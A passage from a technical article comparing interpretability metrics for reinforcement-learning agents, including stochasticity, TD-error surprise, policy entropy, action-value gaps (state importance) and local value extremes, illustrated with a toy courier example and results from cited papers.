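The score rises at first as the Bridge becomes more dangerous, but a Bridge where half of all crossings end in a fall scores the same as a perfectly safe one. Stochasticity as published is therefore highest when outcomes are spread evenly over the range, and it can give a low score to an all-or-nothing gamble. D itself doesn't have this problem. Averaging over actions can also hide a risky action among several safe ones.

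Agents with tables of counts can use a simpler measure. In the appendix to the Frogger paper, Sequeira and Gervasio apply the evenness formula to the states that follow an action. With a 5% chance of a fall and two possible outcomes, going forward on the Bridge would score 0.29. It would score the same if the wind blew the courier back to the Fork instead of causing a fall, because this measure doesn't account for how good or bad the outcomes are.

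Both measures can also detect variation that doesn't come from chance. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) trained agents on deterministic versions of Atari games, but the learned distributions were still often wide and close to bell-shaped. The paper lists three sources of apparent randomness in these games: the agent may be unable to distinguish two situations that lead to different results, its policy changes during training, and its estimates contain errors. In Pong, for instance, exactly when a point registers depends on internal game data that the agent can't see.

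In the *IxDRL* demonstrations, Sequeira and Gervasio sorted a Breakout agent's runs into five groups. The group with the highest Stochasticity contained 70 apparently identical runs, each lasting 740 steps and earning 359 points. The agent had sent the ball above the wall, where it bounced around and destroyed bricks while the paddle's movements had no effect. The high Stochasticity was not a sign of luck in the game. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that it arose because the agent received different rewards in what looked to it like the same situation.

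The agent's own behaviour can also make returns vary. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes the randomness of both the policy and the environment in the aleatoric uncertainty of returns. The courier's exploratory runs earned very different totals, and ten ended in a fall, although every action in its world has a fixed result.

The width of a predicted outcome distribution doesn't measure the agent's ignorance, although ignorance can affect it. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) stresses that distributional methods describe the possible outcomes, not the agent's uncertainty about their average. It proves that an agent that confuses the two when exploring can make arbitrarily bad decisions. Clements and colleagues point out that a network's estimates may be poor in unfamiliar states, so the predicted spread there mixes both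 kinds of uncertainty.

Their solution compares two networks trained on the same task. Each network estimates quantiles, the points that divide the distribution of returns into equally likely parts. Half the average squared difference between the networks' estimates measures epistemic uncertainty, and the covariance of the estimates measures aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose network A estimates an action's low and high quantiles at 10 and 18, and network B estimates them at 12 and 16. The networks differ by 2 at each quantile, so the epistemic part is ½ × 2² = 2. Both networks' estimates average 14, and A's deviate from that average by 4 and B's by 2, so the aleatoric part is 4 × 2 = 8.

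In the cliff experiment, Clements and colleagues compared two cautious agents, one that measured risk by the plain variance of its quantiles and one that used the covariance. The agent using the plain variance overestimated the risk from chance, took longer to identify the safe path and fell more often during training. *Stochasticity* likewise uses the plain spread of a learned distribution, so a high score in a rarely visited state may reflect a lack of data.

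### Surprise

An agent can also be surprised by what happens, whatever the reason. *IxDRL* measures this as *Incongruity*, using the temporal-difference error, which compares the value of the previous state with the reward received and the value of the state that followed:

Incongruity = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The toolkit then divides this error by the range of rewards in the task, which is 40 for the courier. Going forward on the Bridge gives −1 + 20 − 19 = 0, so the step went as expected. If a gust the courier has never met blows it off the Bridge, the error is −20 + 0 − 19 = −39, or −0.98 after division.

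Stepping sideways gives the same -0.98, even though the courier's value for that step, -20, correctly accounted for the fall. The error arises because V(Bridge) assumes that the courier takes the best action. Incongruity therefore reflects poor choices as well as unexpected events. Comparing the outcome with Q(s,a), the value of the action taken, distinguishes the two, because the error is then 0 for the sideways step but still -39 for the gust.

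In their appendix, Sequeira and Gervasio average this second kind of error for each state and action to find situations that are hard to learn. They suggest that a large average may indicate very random outcomes. But once the agent has learned the correct value, random errors cancel out. For example, if gusts hit 5% of forward steps on the Bridge, the correct value of going forward is 17.05. A safe crossing then gives an error of +1.95 and a fall gives -37.05, which average to zero over many attempts. A large average therefore shows that the estimate is still wrong. The spread of the errors would be a better measure of how random the outcomes are.

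The same problem affects Incongruity averaged over whole runs. This average was close to zero for all three agents in the *IxDRL* demonstrations, which Sequeira and Gervasio attribute to the lack of randomness in the rewards, but accurate value estimates would also produce an average near zero in a very random task. Individual peaks are more informative. In the StarCraft battle, for example, Incongruity was high when the agent gained Banshees, aircraft that the enemy could not shoot down, or when the enemy received reinforcements.

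The choice of learning algorithm determines which of these measures are available:

| Measure | What it is meant to capture | What the agent must supply | Typical source | Demonstrated on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness of counts | spread in the choice of action | action counts | any algorithm, with a counter | Frogger |
| Confidence | spread in the choice of action | action probabilities | policy-gradient methods, or value-based ones after conversion | Breakout, Hopper, StarCraft |
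| Familiarity | lack of experience | several predictive models | model-based methods with an ensemble | Hopper |
| Stochasticity | chance in the environment | distributions of outcomes | distributional methods | Breakout, Hopper |
| Incongruity | surprise | rewards and state values | value-based methods, or policy-gradient ones that also learn V | Breakout, Hopper, StarCraft |

### Does high or low entropy mark the important states?

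Sequeira and Gervasio look for uncertainty in states where the agent's policy is spread over many actions. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, instead want to show people *critical states*, in which a few actions are much better than the rest. One of their two definitions selects every state where the entropy of the policy is below a threshold. A self-driving car on an empty motorway can steer or change speed slightly without much effect, so its policy can be random there. When the car in front brakes hard, braking is the only good action, so the policy's entropy should be low.

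Low entropy identifies critical states only if the agent acts randomly wherever its choice doesn't matter, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this randomness. The policy with the highest expected reward always takes the better action, even when the difference is tiny. Huang and colleagues note that the resulting policy may be almost deterministic, in which case every state would have low entropy and look critical.

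They therefore trained their agents with *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness. The agent maximises the expected sum over all steps of

r + α × (entropy of the policy in the current state)

where the temperature α sets the size of the bonus. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, the source of the algorithm that Huang and colleagues used, describe the aim as succeeding at the task while acting as randomly as possible. If several actions seem equally attractive, the policy gives them equal probability. As α approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary one again.

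The agent pays for its randomness in lost reward. At the Gate, the courier loses only one or two points by waiting or going back, but on the Bridge it loses 39 by stepping sideways. It should therefore act more randomly at the Gate. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, proved that the best policy under this objective is a softmax:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/α)

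The Q in their theorem is a "soft" action value, which includes the entropy bonuses that the agent expects later, but the courier's ordinary action values are enough to show the main effect. On the Bridge at temperature 1, the relative weights are 1 for going forward, e⁻¹ (0.37) for waiting and e⁻³⁹ (practically zero) for stepping sideways. The probabilities are therefore 0.73, 0.27 and 0, and the evenness is 0.53. At the Gate, the probabilities are 0.67 for going forward, 0.24 for waiting and 0.09 for going back, and the evenness is 0.76.

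| State | Evenness from counts | Softmax, α = 0.1 | Softmax, α = 1 | Softmax, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Corridor | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Fork | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Bridge | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Gate | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

With raw counts, the Gate has the lowest evenness, so a rule that flags low entropy would show people a state where mistakes have almost no consequences. With a softmax at temperature 1, the rule flags the Bridge instead. At temperature 0.1, the policy is nearly deterministic everywhere except the Fork, so four states look equally critical. At temperature 20, only the Bridge stands out, although the courier would step sideways on about 7% of its turns there.

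With soft action values at temperature 1, the Bridge also has the lowest evenness, at 0.60, while the other states score 0.88 or more. But the temperature has to suit the scale of the rewards, and at this setting the courier performs poorly. Its entropy bonus can be as high as 1.10 per step, which more than cancels the penalty of 1 for each extra step, and it goes forward from the Corridor only 12% of the time.

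Even at a suitable temperature, low entropy shows that some actions are much worse than others but not how much worse. If the penalty for falling from the Bridge were 200 points instead of 20, the evenness at temperature 1 would still be 0.53, because the probability of stepping sideways is already close to zero.

Huang and colleagues found that their other definition, which compares the best action value in a state with the average, was more reliable in practice. They explain that a policy may exploit features of the environment, such as action clipping, to increase its entropy. For example, in a driving simulator that accepts steering commands between -1 and 1, any command above 1 has the same effect as 1. Where the sharpest possible turn is needed, a policy could spread its commands between 1 and 5 and collect an entropy bonus. Its entropy in that state would be high even though every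 command would turn the car equally sharply.

Results from *IxDRL* support Huang's interpretation for agents with this kind of training. The Hopper agent learned with Soft Actor-Critic, and its Confidence in controlling the foot joint rose as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when Sequeira and Gervasio observe that moving the foot has little effect. They say the Breakout agent's Confidence is low for a similar reason, because moving the paddle left or right matters only when the ball arrives. Interpreting low Confidence as doubt would suggest asking a person for guidance at these moments, which would waste their time.

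In one run, the StarCraft agent's behavior looked more like doubt. Its Confidence in how to use its Banshees was usually high, but dropped suddenly when they stopped attacking the enemy's main building and turned away as the ground units entered a fight. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that a person could guide the agent in such situations or retrain it to keep its ground units out of the fight. They did not test whether a different order would have produced a better result.

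Entropy is also an ambiguous signal in agents built on language models. *ExpSeek* (2026) tested whether entropy could identify wrong steps by agents that search the web. For intermediate steps, the AUC was 0.62, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong step had higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wrong and correct steps overlapped heavily because the agents explored several paths, which produced high entropy even when they were doing well. Entropy worked better for the steps in which the agents gave their answers, with an AUC of 0.72. Contrary to Huang's rule, *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that steps with higher entropy tended to matter more in a language-model search agent.

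Low entropy can also hide mistakes, because an agent may be confidently wrong. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own training method, which tries alternative continuations from high-entropy points in a run. Searching every state would take too much computation, so the method may miss some confident errors that the agent could have recovered from. The method uses entropy only to choose which points to examine, then uses the results of the continuations to decide which of those points to learn from.

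## Differences between action values: states where the choice matters

Unlike entropy, the difference between two action values measures how much reward the agent expects to lose by choosing the lower-valued action. On the Bridge, going forward is worth 19 and stepping sideways is worth -20, so the courier can lose 39 points by choosing wrong. At the Dock, it can lose 1 point. The best-known metric of this kind comes from research on how one agent can teach another.

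### From advice to summaries

The idea goes back to *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996), which concerned a learner that can ask a teacher what to do. According to *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), the learner asked for advice when its action values in a state were close together. A small gap suggested that the learner had not yet identified the best action, so the gap served as a measure of confidence.

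In later work, the teacher decided when to give advice. Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, began with a method based on counts. The teacher was most likely to give advice in states where it had updated its action values more often than the student had. In a maze, students learned about as well as they did with advice spread evenly over all states, using roughly a hundredth as much advice. Counts identify states where the teacher has more experience than the student, but they don't measure how harmful a mistake would be.

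A year later, Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, gave the teacher a fixed number of pieces of advice and had it save them for states with a high *state importance*:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

This is Clouse's gap, but calculated from the values of a fully trained teacher. The choice doesn't matter if all actions in a state have the same value, but a wrong move could lose the game if the values are far apart. A large gap therefore meant high stakes and was a reason for the teacher to give advice, whereas Clouse's learner had asked for advice when the gap was small.

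In Pac-Man, the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. When Torrey and Taylor gave teacher and student the same learning algorithm and the same description of the game, saving advice for important states worked slightly better than giving it all at the start. The advantage disappeared with some other pairings, such as a teacher with a cruder description of the game than the student's. The comparison also slightly favoured saving advice for important states, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pair and reported the best one. A rule that gave advice only when the state was important and the student was about to make a mistake did better in every Pac-Man experiment, since advice matters less in an important state if the student would have chosen correctly anyway.

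Amir, Kamar and colleagues compared the two interpretations of the gap. One student asked for help when its own gap was below 30, as in Clouse's approach, and another asked when its gap was above 50. Both learned faster than a student without advice, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The best rule used the teacher's gap together with the student's mistakes. After 200 training games, it led to an average score of 3,056, against 2,688 for the next best rule. The researchers attribute this to the teacher's better knowledge of the game, since a student's value estimates are noisy.

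Ofra Amir, the first author of that comparison, then reused the formula in HIGHLIGHTS to choose moments to show to a person. Amir and Amir argue that a good summary shows what the agent does in states the viewer would consider important, such as those where a mistake would have very serious consequences. The values come from the agent being examined, which may be poorly trained, instead of from an expert teacher. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses the formula for the HIGHLIGHTS summaries that serve as the baseline in its user study.

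### Three formulas

Huang and colleagues, whose entropy-based definition of critical states ran into trouble with steering commands, also proposed a definition based on values. A state is critical if

max Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s,a) > t

where |A| is the number of actions and t is a threshold. The formula subtracts the average action value from the best one. Huang and colleagues justify it by describing critical states as those in which acting randomly would turn out much worse than acting optimally.

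A third formula subtracts the second-highest action value from the highest. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses it for Pac-Man, but uses the highest value minus the lowest for a driving game. *I Don't Think So* (2021), which compares agents by showing moments where they disagree, uses the third formula for its HIGHLIGHTS baseline. Both papers credit it to earlier work by Tobias Huber and colleagues.

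The three formulas give the courier's states these scores:

| State | Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 16, 15, 15 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Corridor | 17, 16, 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fork | 18, 18, 17 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Bridge | 19, 18, -20 | 39 | 13.33 | 1 |
| Gate | 20, 19, 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two formulas single out the Bridge. Because waiting on the Bridge is nearly as good as going forward, the third formula gives it the same score as the Dock, where nothing can go wrong.

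Each formula measures how much the agent would lose by making one mistake, assuming that it acts as well as it can afterwards. Best minus worst gives the loss from the most harmful action available, so it is an upper limit. Best minus average gives the average loss from an action picked at random. Best minus second best gives the loss from taking the runner-up, which is the smallest loss that any departure from the best action can cause. On the Bridge, a courier with a faulty wheel that could send it in any direction could lose as much as 39, while one that only ever hesitates between its two best options could lose 1.

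The formulas also differ in how the number of good actions affects the score. Suppose that three actions are worth 10, 0 and 0 in one state, where only one is good, and 10, 10 and 0 in another, where two are. Best minus worst gives both states a score of 10. Best minus average gives 6.67 and 3.33. Best minus second best gives 10 and 0, so it is well suited to finding states where the agent has only one good action. Huang and colleagues' formula flags the Bridge because one of its three actions is so bad. The other two are fine, so the Bridge isn't critical in the sense of having few good actions.

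### Riskiness in IxDRL

The difference between these assumptions matters for *Riskiness*, a metric in the *IxDRL* toolkit. Sequeira and Gervasio say that it measures the impact of the "worst-case scenario" at each step and is best computed as the highest action value minus the lowest. That is state importance under another name. For their own agents, which had no action values, they used this formula:

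Riskiness = 2 × (highest π(a|s) − second-highest π(a|s)) − 1

The formula replaces values with probabilities and the worst action with the second best. With the action frequencies from the courier's log, Riskiness is 0.7 at the Gate, 0.33 on the Bridge and -1 at the Fork. The Gate is the riskiest state by this measure because the courier nearly always went forward there.

Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge that this version will usually resemble Confidence, and for the courier the two metrics rank all five states in the same order. They add that this version may help find situations where one action is much less desirable than the others. But if an agent divides its choices equally between two actions and never takes the third, Riskiness is -1, its lowest value, no matter how disastrous the third action is.

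duo-ai's *Logit Algorithms*, a documentation page for software in which a novice agent can request help, gives the same difference between probabilities almost the opposite meaning. It calls the difference the "margin" and uses it as a confidence score. The novice asks for help when the margin is low, so a person who took high Riskiness as a cue to step in would do so exactly when this novice would not ask for help. Riskiness from a policy-gradient agent is better read as a second measure of how certain the agent is about its choice.

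### Disasters nobody would choose

Amir and Amir note that their measure, the difference between the best and worst action values, may make little sense in domains with many possible actions, because the agent will never consider the worst one. Their Pac-Man agents had at most four moves in any state, and running into a ghost was a realistic mistake, but other agents can take actions that are terrible in every state.

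Suppose that the courier gets a power-off button that ends the run with a reward of -100. It never presses the button, so its behaviour doesn't change, but the scores do:

| State | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best | Average loss in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 116 | 29.50 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Corridor | 117 | 30.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fork | 118 | 29.75 | 0 | 0.17 |
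| Bridge | 119 | 39.75 | 1 | 3.38 |
| Gate | 120 | 30.75 | 1 | 0.15 |

The worst action now has the same value in every state, so best minus worst ranks the states by state value and puts the Gate first. Best minus average still puts the Bridge first, but by a much smaller ratio than before.

Amir and Amir suggest two possible improvements, without giving formulas: the variance of the action values, or a measure of *regret*, the reward lost by not taking the best action. Variance doesn't help in the courier example. It ranks the Bridge far above the other states when there is no button, but adding the button makes the Bridge's variance the lowest of the five. This is because the button lowers the average action value, and -20 is closer to that lower average than the other ordinary values are.

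Regret works better here. The last column of the table shows the loss from each action in the log, averaged over all visits to the state. On the Bridge, the courier waited 15 times, losing 1 point each time, and stepped sideways 10 times, losing 39 points each time. That makes 405 points over 120 visits, or 3.38 per visit. The button doesn't affect this average because the courier never pressed it. Over all five states, the losses total 580 points in 100 runs, or 5.8 per run, which is the difference between the 16 points of a perfect run and the courier's average of 10.2. The Bridge accounts for 70% of that difference.

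This measure uses the mistakes the agent actually made instead of an assumed one, so it needs a log that contains some. The trained courier always takes an action it rates best, so its regret is zero everywhere. Zero regret shows that the courier chooses well only if its action values are right, because regret is calculated from those values. Someone who wants to know what could go wrong on the Bridge after training has to assume a mistake again.

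### How many actions there are

Scores also depend on how the designer divides behaviour into actions. Suppose the Bridge had nine more harmless ways of waiting, all worth 18. Best minus average would fall from 13.33 to 4.08. With nine more ways of falling instead, it would rise to 32.58. A fall would be just as bad in each case, but the chance of a random action causing one would change. Best minus worst would stay at 39 and best minus second best at 1.

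Huang and colleagues' simulated car could change its steering angle by any amount between -1 and 1, so they had to split this range into 200 equal steps to calculate the average. Because the steps are equal, the average is easy to interpret as the result of turning the wheel by a random amount. Named actions, such as "wait" and "turn round", have no such natural spacing.

Duplicate actions cause problems for best minus second best, but in the version of Pac-Man that Septon and colleagues used, redundant actions were a problem for best minus worst. Four of the nine actions are diagonal moves, which are redundant because the game converts each one into an ordinary move to one side. According to Septon and colleagues, the agents often ignore these actions completely and always give them low values. Best minus worst would then compare the best move with one of these ignored actions, so they subtracted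 the second-best action's value instead.

The choice works only because the agents misjudge the values of diagonal moves. A diagonal that the game converts into "up" has the same true value as "up". If an agent learned this, the gap between its best and second-best values would be zero wherever the best move had a duplicate, even with a ghost one step away. Likewise, the courier's Fork scores zero because left and right both lead to the Bridge. Merging equivalent actions before scoring would avoid this problem, but only if we know which actions are equivalent.

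Errors in the estimates make the score depend on the number of actions, even without duplicates. Suppose all actions in a state are equally good, but each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average gap between the highest and lowest estimates would be 1.1 with two actions, 2.1 with four and 5.5 with 200. In Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man game, most places allow only some of the four moves, so a junction will tend to score higher than a corridor even if the choice of move doesn't matter in either. The effect is small when real differences are hundreds of points, as in that game, but it can determine the order of states whose scores are otherwise close.

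### Actions the agent has hardly tried

An agent that is learning well takes bad actions less often over time, so its value estimate for the worst action in a state tends to be based on the least experience. Best minus worst depends on this estimate. In the courier's log, the value of going forward on the Bridge is based on 95 attempts, and the value of stepping sideways is based on 10. Ten attempts are plenty for the courier because its actions always have the same result, but they would not be enough in a windy world where each attempt could end differently.

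If an action has never been tried, the score depends on the starting value the programmer chose for it. Suppose that all estimates start at zero and that someone steers the courier straight to the goal in every training run. After enough runs, the values along the route are correct, but every other action still has a value of zero. Best minus worst then gives 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20, which are the state values. The Gate looks more important than the Bridge, and the courier has no information about falling. Torrey and Taylor note that programmers usually choose either optimistic or pessimistic starting values, so two agents with the same experience can have different scores.

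A neural network estimates the values of untried actions by extrapolating from similar situations, rather than leaving them at a fixed starting value. These estimates may be reasonable or far off. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists reliance on inexact estimates as a limitation of summary methods.

One way around the problem is to look one step ahead. Luss and colleagues calculated action values for their version of Pac-Man by adding the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state. Huang and colleagues suggest simulating each action for one step when the agent has learned only state values. For the steered courier, simulating a sideways step would show that it ends the run with -20, even though the courier had never taken one. The method needs a simulator or a model of the environment, and the agent's value for the next state must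 still be roughly correct.

Even with accurate action values, the chosen clips may show viewers little they didn't expect. When Luss and colleagues applied best minus worst to their Pacman policy, trained to eat all the food, the important states were those with Pacman right next to some food. The formula worked as intended, because eating the food and moving away from it lead to very different totals. But most viewers would already expect an agent that collects food to eat the piece in front of it.

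### Agents that misjudge the stakes

A poorly trained agent can misjudge whole states, not only rare actions. Amir and Amir warn that low-quality agents may fail to recognise the states that people would consider important. For example, after the courier makes two straight runs to the goal with a learning rate of 0.5, its values for going forward are 15 at the Gate, 4.25 on the Bridge and -0.75 in the other three states, and its other values are still zero. State importance is therefore 15 at the Gate and 4.25 on the Bridge, while the true figures are 2 and 39. A one-clip summary of this courier would show it at the Gate instead of on the Bridge.

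Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, so that the choice of clips doesn't depend only on the scores of the agent being shown. Errors that differ from agent to agent would then partly cancel out. But the scores would need a common scale. If one courier had trained with all rewards multiplied by ten, its importance score for the Bridge would be 390 and would dominate any simple average. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* also notes that value functions are difficult to compare between agents. Averaging the ranks of states instead of their scores would solve the scale problem, but it would not correct a mistake that all the agents share, such as never having tried to step sideways.

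*Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) instead scores decisions without using the agent's values, treating the policy as a black box. In its CartPole example, an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. The pole is upright most of the time, but the method finds that the agent's decisions matter more when the pole is close to falling.

Huang and colleagues see the agent's misjudgements as useful in themselves. They propose showing people which states the agent treats as critical, so that they can compare this with their own view. A passenger may decide not to get into a self-driving car that treats stopping at an empty pedestrian crossing as critical, or that doesn't treat stopping at a red light as critical. On this view, using better agents to correct the scores would hide the mistakes people need to see.

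In their driving experiment, Huang and colleagues compared a policy trained for 10,000 iterations with one trained for 3,000. The two crashed at similar rates, once per 700 steps and once per 640, but the second policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. All the critical states of the first policy looked reasonable to Huang and colleagues. The second policy's critical states came from simpler situations on average, and in two of them the choice of action wasn't really critical. The critical states thus pointed to a difference that was hard to see from the crash rates, although two policies are too few to show that this happens regularly.

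The argument is stronger for false alarms than for omissions. A knowledgeable viewer can see a false alarm in the summary and object to it, but to detect an omission, the viewer has to notice that, for example, no clip shows a red light. Even then, the reason may be that the summary had room for only ten clips. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that spotting omissions requires people to generalise correctly from the states they have seen, and that the approach assumes a viewer who knows the task. They also leave open whether to trust a policy that performs very well but has the wrong critical states, though they suspect it will fail in situations unlike those in its training.

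Pooled scores are better for seeing how an agent behaves where the stakes are high, and the agent's own scores are better for finding out what it has learned. It would also make sense to compare them. If a state scores high for several good agents but low for the examined agent, that agent has probably missed the state's importance. Including a clip of the state would mean the viewer doesn't have to guess what the agent missed.

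### Adding closeness to the goal

A recent variant applies state importance to whole runs. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, argue that the gap between the best and worst action values doesn't show how committed the agent is to its course. A state can have a large gap even though several actions are good, as the Bridge does. They therefore multiply the gap by a second term:

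I(s,a) = (max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)) × R(s,a)

The score of a run is the average of I(s,a) over its steps. Clifford F and colleagues tried several versions of R, including one minus the evenness of the policy and the size of the temporal-difference error. They prefer a version they call V-Goal, which is meant to measure closeness to the goal:

R(s) = |V(s) / V(final state)|

They tested the metric on runs collected throughout training, so the data contained both good and bad behaviour. For each version of the metric, they took the five highest-ranked runs and checked how well the agent had done in them. The tasks were Acrobot, in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a certain height in as few steps as possible, and LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land within 1,000 steps.

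| Metric | Acrobot: steps | Acrobot: reward | LunarLander: steps | LunarLander: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap only | 70.0 | -69.0 | 1,000 | 116.9 |
| Gap × evenness-based confidence | 73.2 | -72.2 | 871 | 121.3 |
| Gap × normalised state value | 70.0 | -69.0 | 1,000 | 120.6 |
| Gap × relative value of the action taken | 70.0 | -69.0 | 433 | 188.1 |
| Gap × V-Goal | 68.8 | -67.8 | 319 | 207.1 |

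V-Goal came first in both tasks, by about one step in Acrobot and by a large margin in LunarLander. There, the five runs ranked highest by the gap alone all reached the time limit, while those chosen with V-Goal were mostly much shorter and earned far more reward.

Clifford F and colleagues then tested alternatives to the best run found with V-Goal and the best run found with the gap alone. At each step of a run, they made the agent choose a different action and then let it continue under its usual policy. Every alternative to the V-Goal run took longer in Acrobot and earned less in LunarLander. Some alternatives to the run chosen by the gap alone were better than the original. The comparison is meant to help people understand why the agent took one path and not another.

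Closeness to the goal is a less certain explanation for the result. The normalised state value is also meant to measure closeness, but in LunarLander it did hardly better than the gap alone. In Acrobot, the agent loses a point for each step before the end, so state values are negative and approach zero near the goal. The V-Goal ratio ignores the sign, so, calculated as written, it is largest when the arm is far from its goal.

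The courier example shows another difficulty. The table gives scores for three runs, with the Gate as the final state for V-Goal. The last column uses the version of R that measures how many standard deviations the chosen action's value is above or below the average in that state.

| Run | Total reward | Gap only | Gap × V-Goal | Gap × relative value of the action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 16 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
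| Ten waits on the Bridge, then to the goal | 6 | 29.0 | 27.5 | 20.0 |
| Falls from the Bridge | -23 | 10.8 | 10.1 | -12.6 |

The first two metrics rank the perfect run last, below the run that ends in a fall. Neither the gap nor V-Goal depends on the action the courier takes, so stepping off the Bridge counts for as much as crossing it. The third metric takes the action into account and ranks the fall last. All three give the highest score to the run that dawdles on the Bridge, because a run's average rises when the courier spends more of its time in an important state. Something similar may have happened in LunarLander, where a craft that hovers until time runs out may spend most of the run in states where the wrong thrust would be disastrous.

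The tests also measured how well the metric finds the runs with the highest reward, which one can do without an importance metric by sorting the runs by reward. Clifford F and colleagues did not test whether the states in a highly ranked run teach people anything about the agent. They note that ranking whole runs is less useful for a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly all equally good. For such agents they suggest looking for the few critical states within a single run, which is close to the goal of HIGHLIGHTS in 2018.

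## Local highs and lows of the value function

State importance compares the actions available in one state, while local maxima and minima compare a state's value with the values of the states that follow it. The two metrics can give completely different results. For example, the Bridge has by far the highest state importance in the courier's world, but its value of 19 is unremarkable, one point above the Fork's and one below the Gate's.

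In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal searched separately for low values, high values and large differences in value. They trained a network to generate images of a game, then used it to find images that met a chosen target. The first target was a state where even the best action has a low value. In the submarine game Seaquest, this search produced moments shortly before the agent lost. The second was a state where even the worst action has a high value. The third was a state where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value, such as a spot near the air supply in an underwater game. If the targets used plain maxima and minima instead of smoothed ones, the states that best met them would be the Dock, the Gate and the Bridge, respectively.

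### Favourable and adverse situations

Sequeira and Gervasio define the local extremes using the transitions in the agent's log. Let T(s) be the set of states that followed s at least once, whatever action the agent took. Then

s is a local minimum if V(s) ≤ V(s′) for every s′ in T(s)

s is a local maximum if V(s) ≥ V(s′) for every s′ in T(s)

A local maximum of the value function can be interpreted as a favourable situation or a learned goal, such as winning a game or reaching a higher level. It need not be the end of the task. In the arcade game Asteroids, for example, destroying an asteroid may be a local maximum even though more asteroids will soon appear. Clips of maxima let people check whether the agent is pursuing what its designer intended.

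They interpret minima as "highly adverse situations" that the agent tries to avoid and where moving to any other state would be an improvement. Chance in the environment can also put an agent in such a state. Clips of minima are meant to show how well the agent copes with difficulty.

To test these definitions on the courier, we need a value for the end of a run. We set it to 0 because no more rewards follow.

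| State | V(s) | States that followed, with their values | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 16 | Corridor 17, Dock 16 | minimum |
| Corridor | 17 | Fork 18, Corridor 17, Dock 16 | neither |
| Fork | 18 | Bridge 19, Fork 18 | minimum |
| Bridge | 19 | Gate 20, Bridge 19, end of run 0 | neither |
| Gate | 20 | Gate 20, Bridge 19, end of run 0 | maximum |

The Gate fits the interpretation, since the courier is one step from its goal. The Dock and the Fork don't, because nothing adverse can happen in either place. The Dock is a minimum because the route starts there, and the Fork is one because the courier cannot go back from it. The Bridge is the only dangerous state, and the ten falls in the log are the best evidence of that danger. Without those falls, the Bridge would be a minimum and would count as adverse.

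### Why progress produces minima

The rule for action values explains these labels. If an agent takes its best action and the result is certain, then V(s) = r + γV(s′), which gives

V(s′) − V(s) = (1 − γ)V(s′) − r

Suppose that V(s′) is positive and that r is zero or a small penalty. The right-hand side can't be negative, so the value stays the same or rises. When V(s′) is positive, the value can fall only if the step earns a positive reward. An agent that makes steady progress towards a distant reward therefore passes through a series of states that look like minima, and reaches a maximum just before it collects the reward.

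The trained courier, for example, always moves forward. In its log, the Dock, Corridor, Fork and Bridge each lead only to a state with a higher value, so four of the five states are local minima.

The Frogger results follow the same pattern. The optimised agent had seven maxima and four minima among its 348 states. The maxima were states where the frog sat on a log facing a lilypad, one move away from a reward of 5,000 points. The minima were the bottom corners of the screen and the states in which a new frog starts. A new frog appears when the previous one dies or reaches a lilypad, so a starting state does not necessarily mean the agent is doing badly.

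Maxima were more informative for the fear-water agent. Sequeira and Gervasio also ran a check for "contradictory goals", which compares an agent's maxima with a list of goals from its designer. In Frogger, it flags any maximum without a lilypad directly to the north. It flagged all three of the fear-water agent's maxima and none of those of the optimised and high-vision agents. The fear-water agent's highest-valued state had water to the north, a car to the south and the edge of the screen to the west. "Learned goal" may be too strong a term for this state. The agent never reached a lilypad, so it had no positive rewards to learn from, and this state presumably had the smallest expected loss.

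Sequeira and Gervasio say in a footnote that maxima and minima often occurred when their agents were doing well or badly, but that more experiments are needed to characterise all the situations in which they might occur. For the courier, a minimum can simply be a place where the only possible move is forward.

### How the log changes the labels

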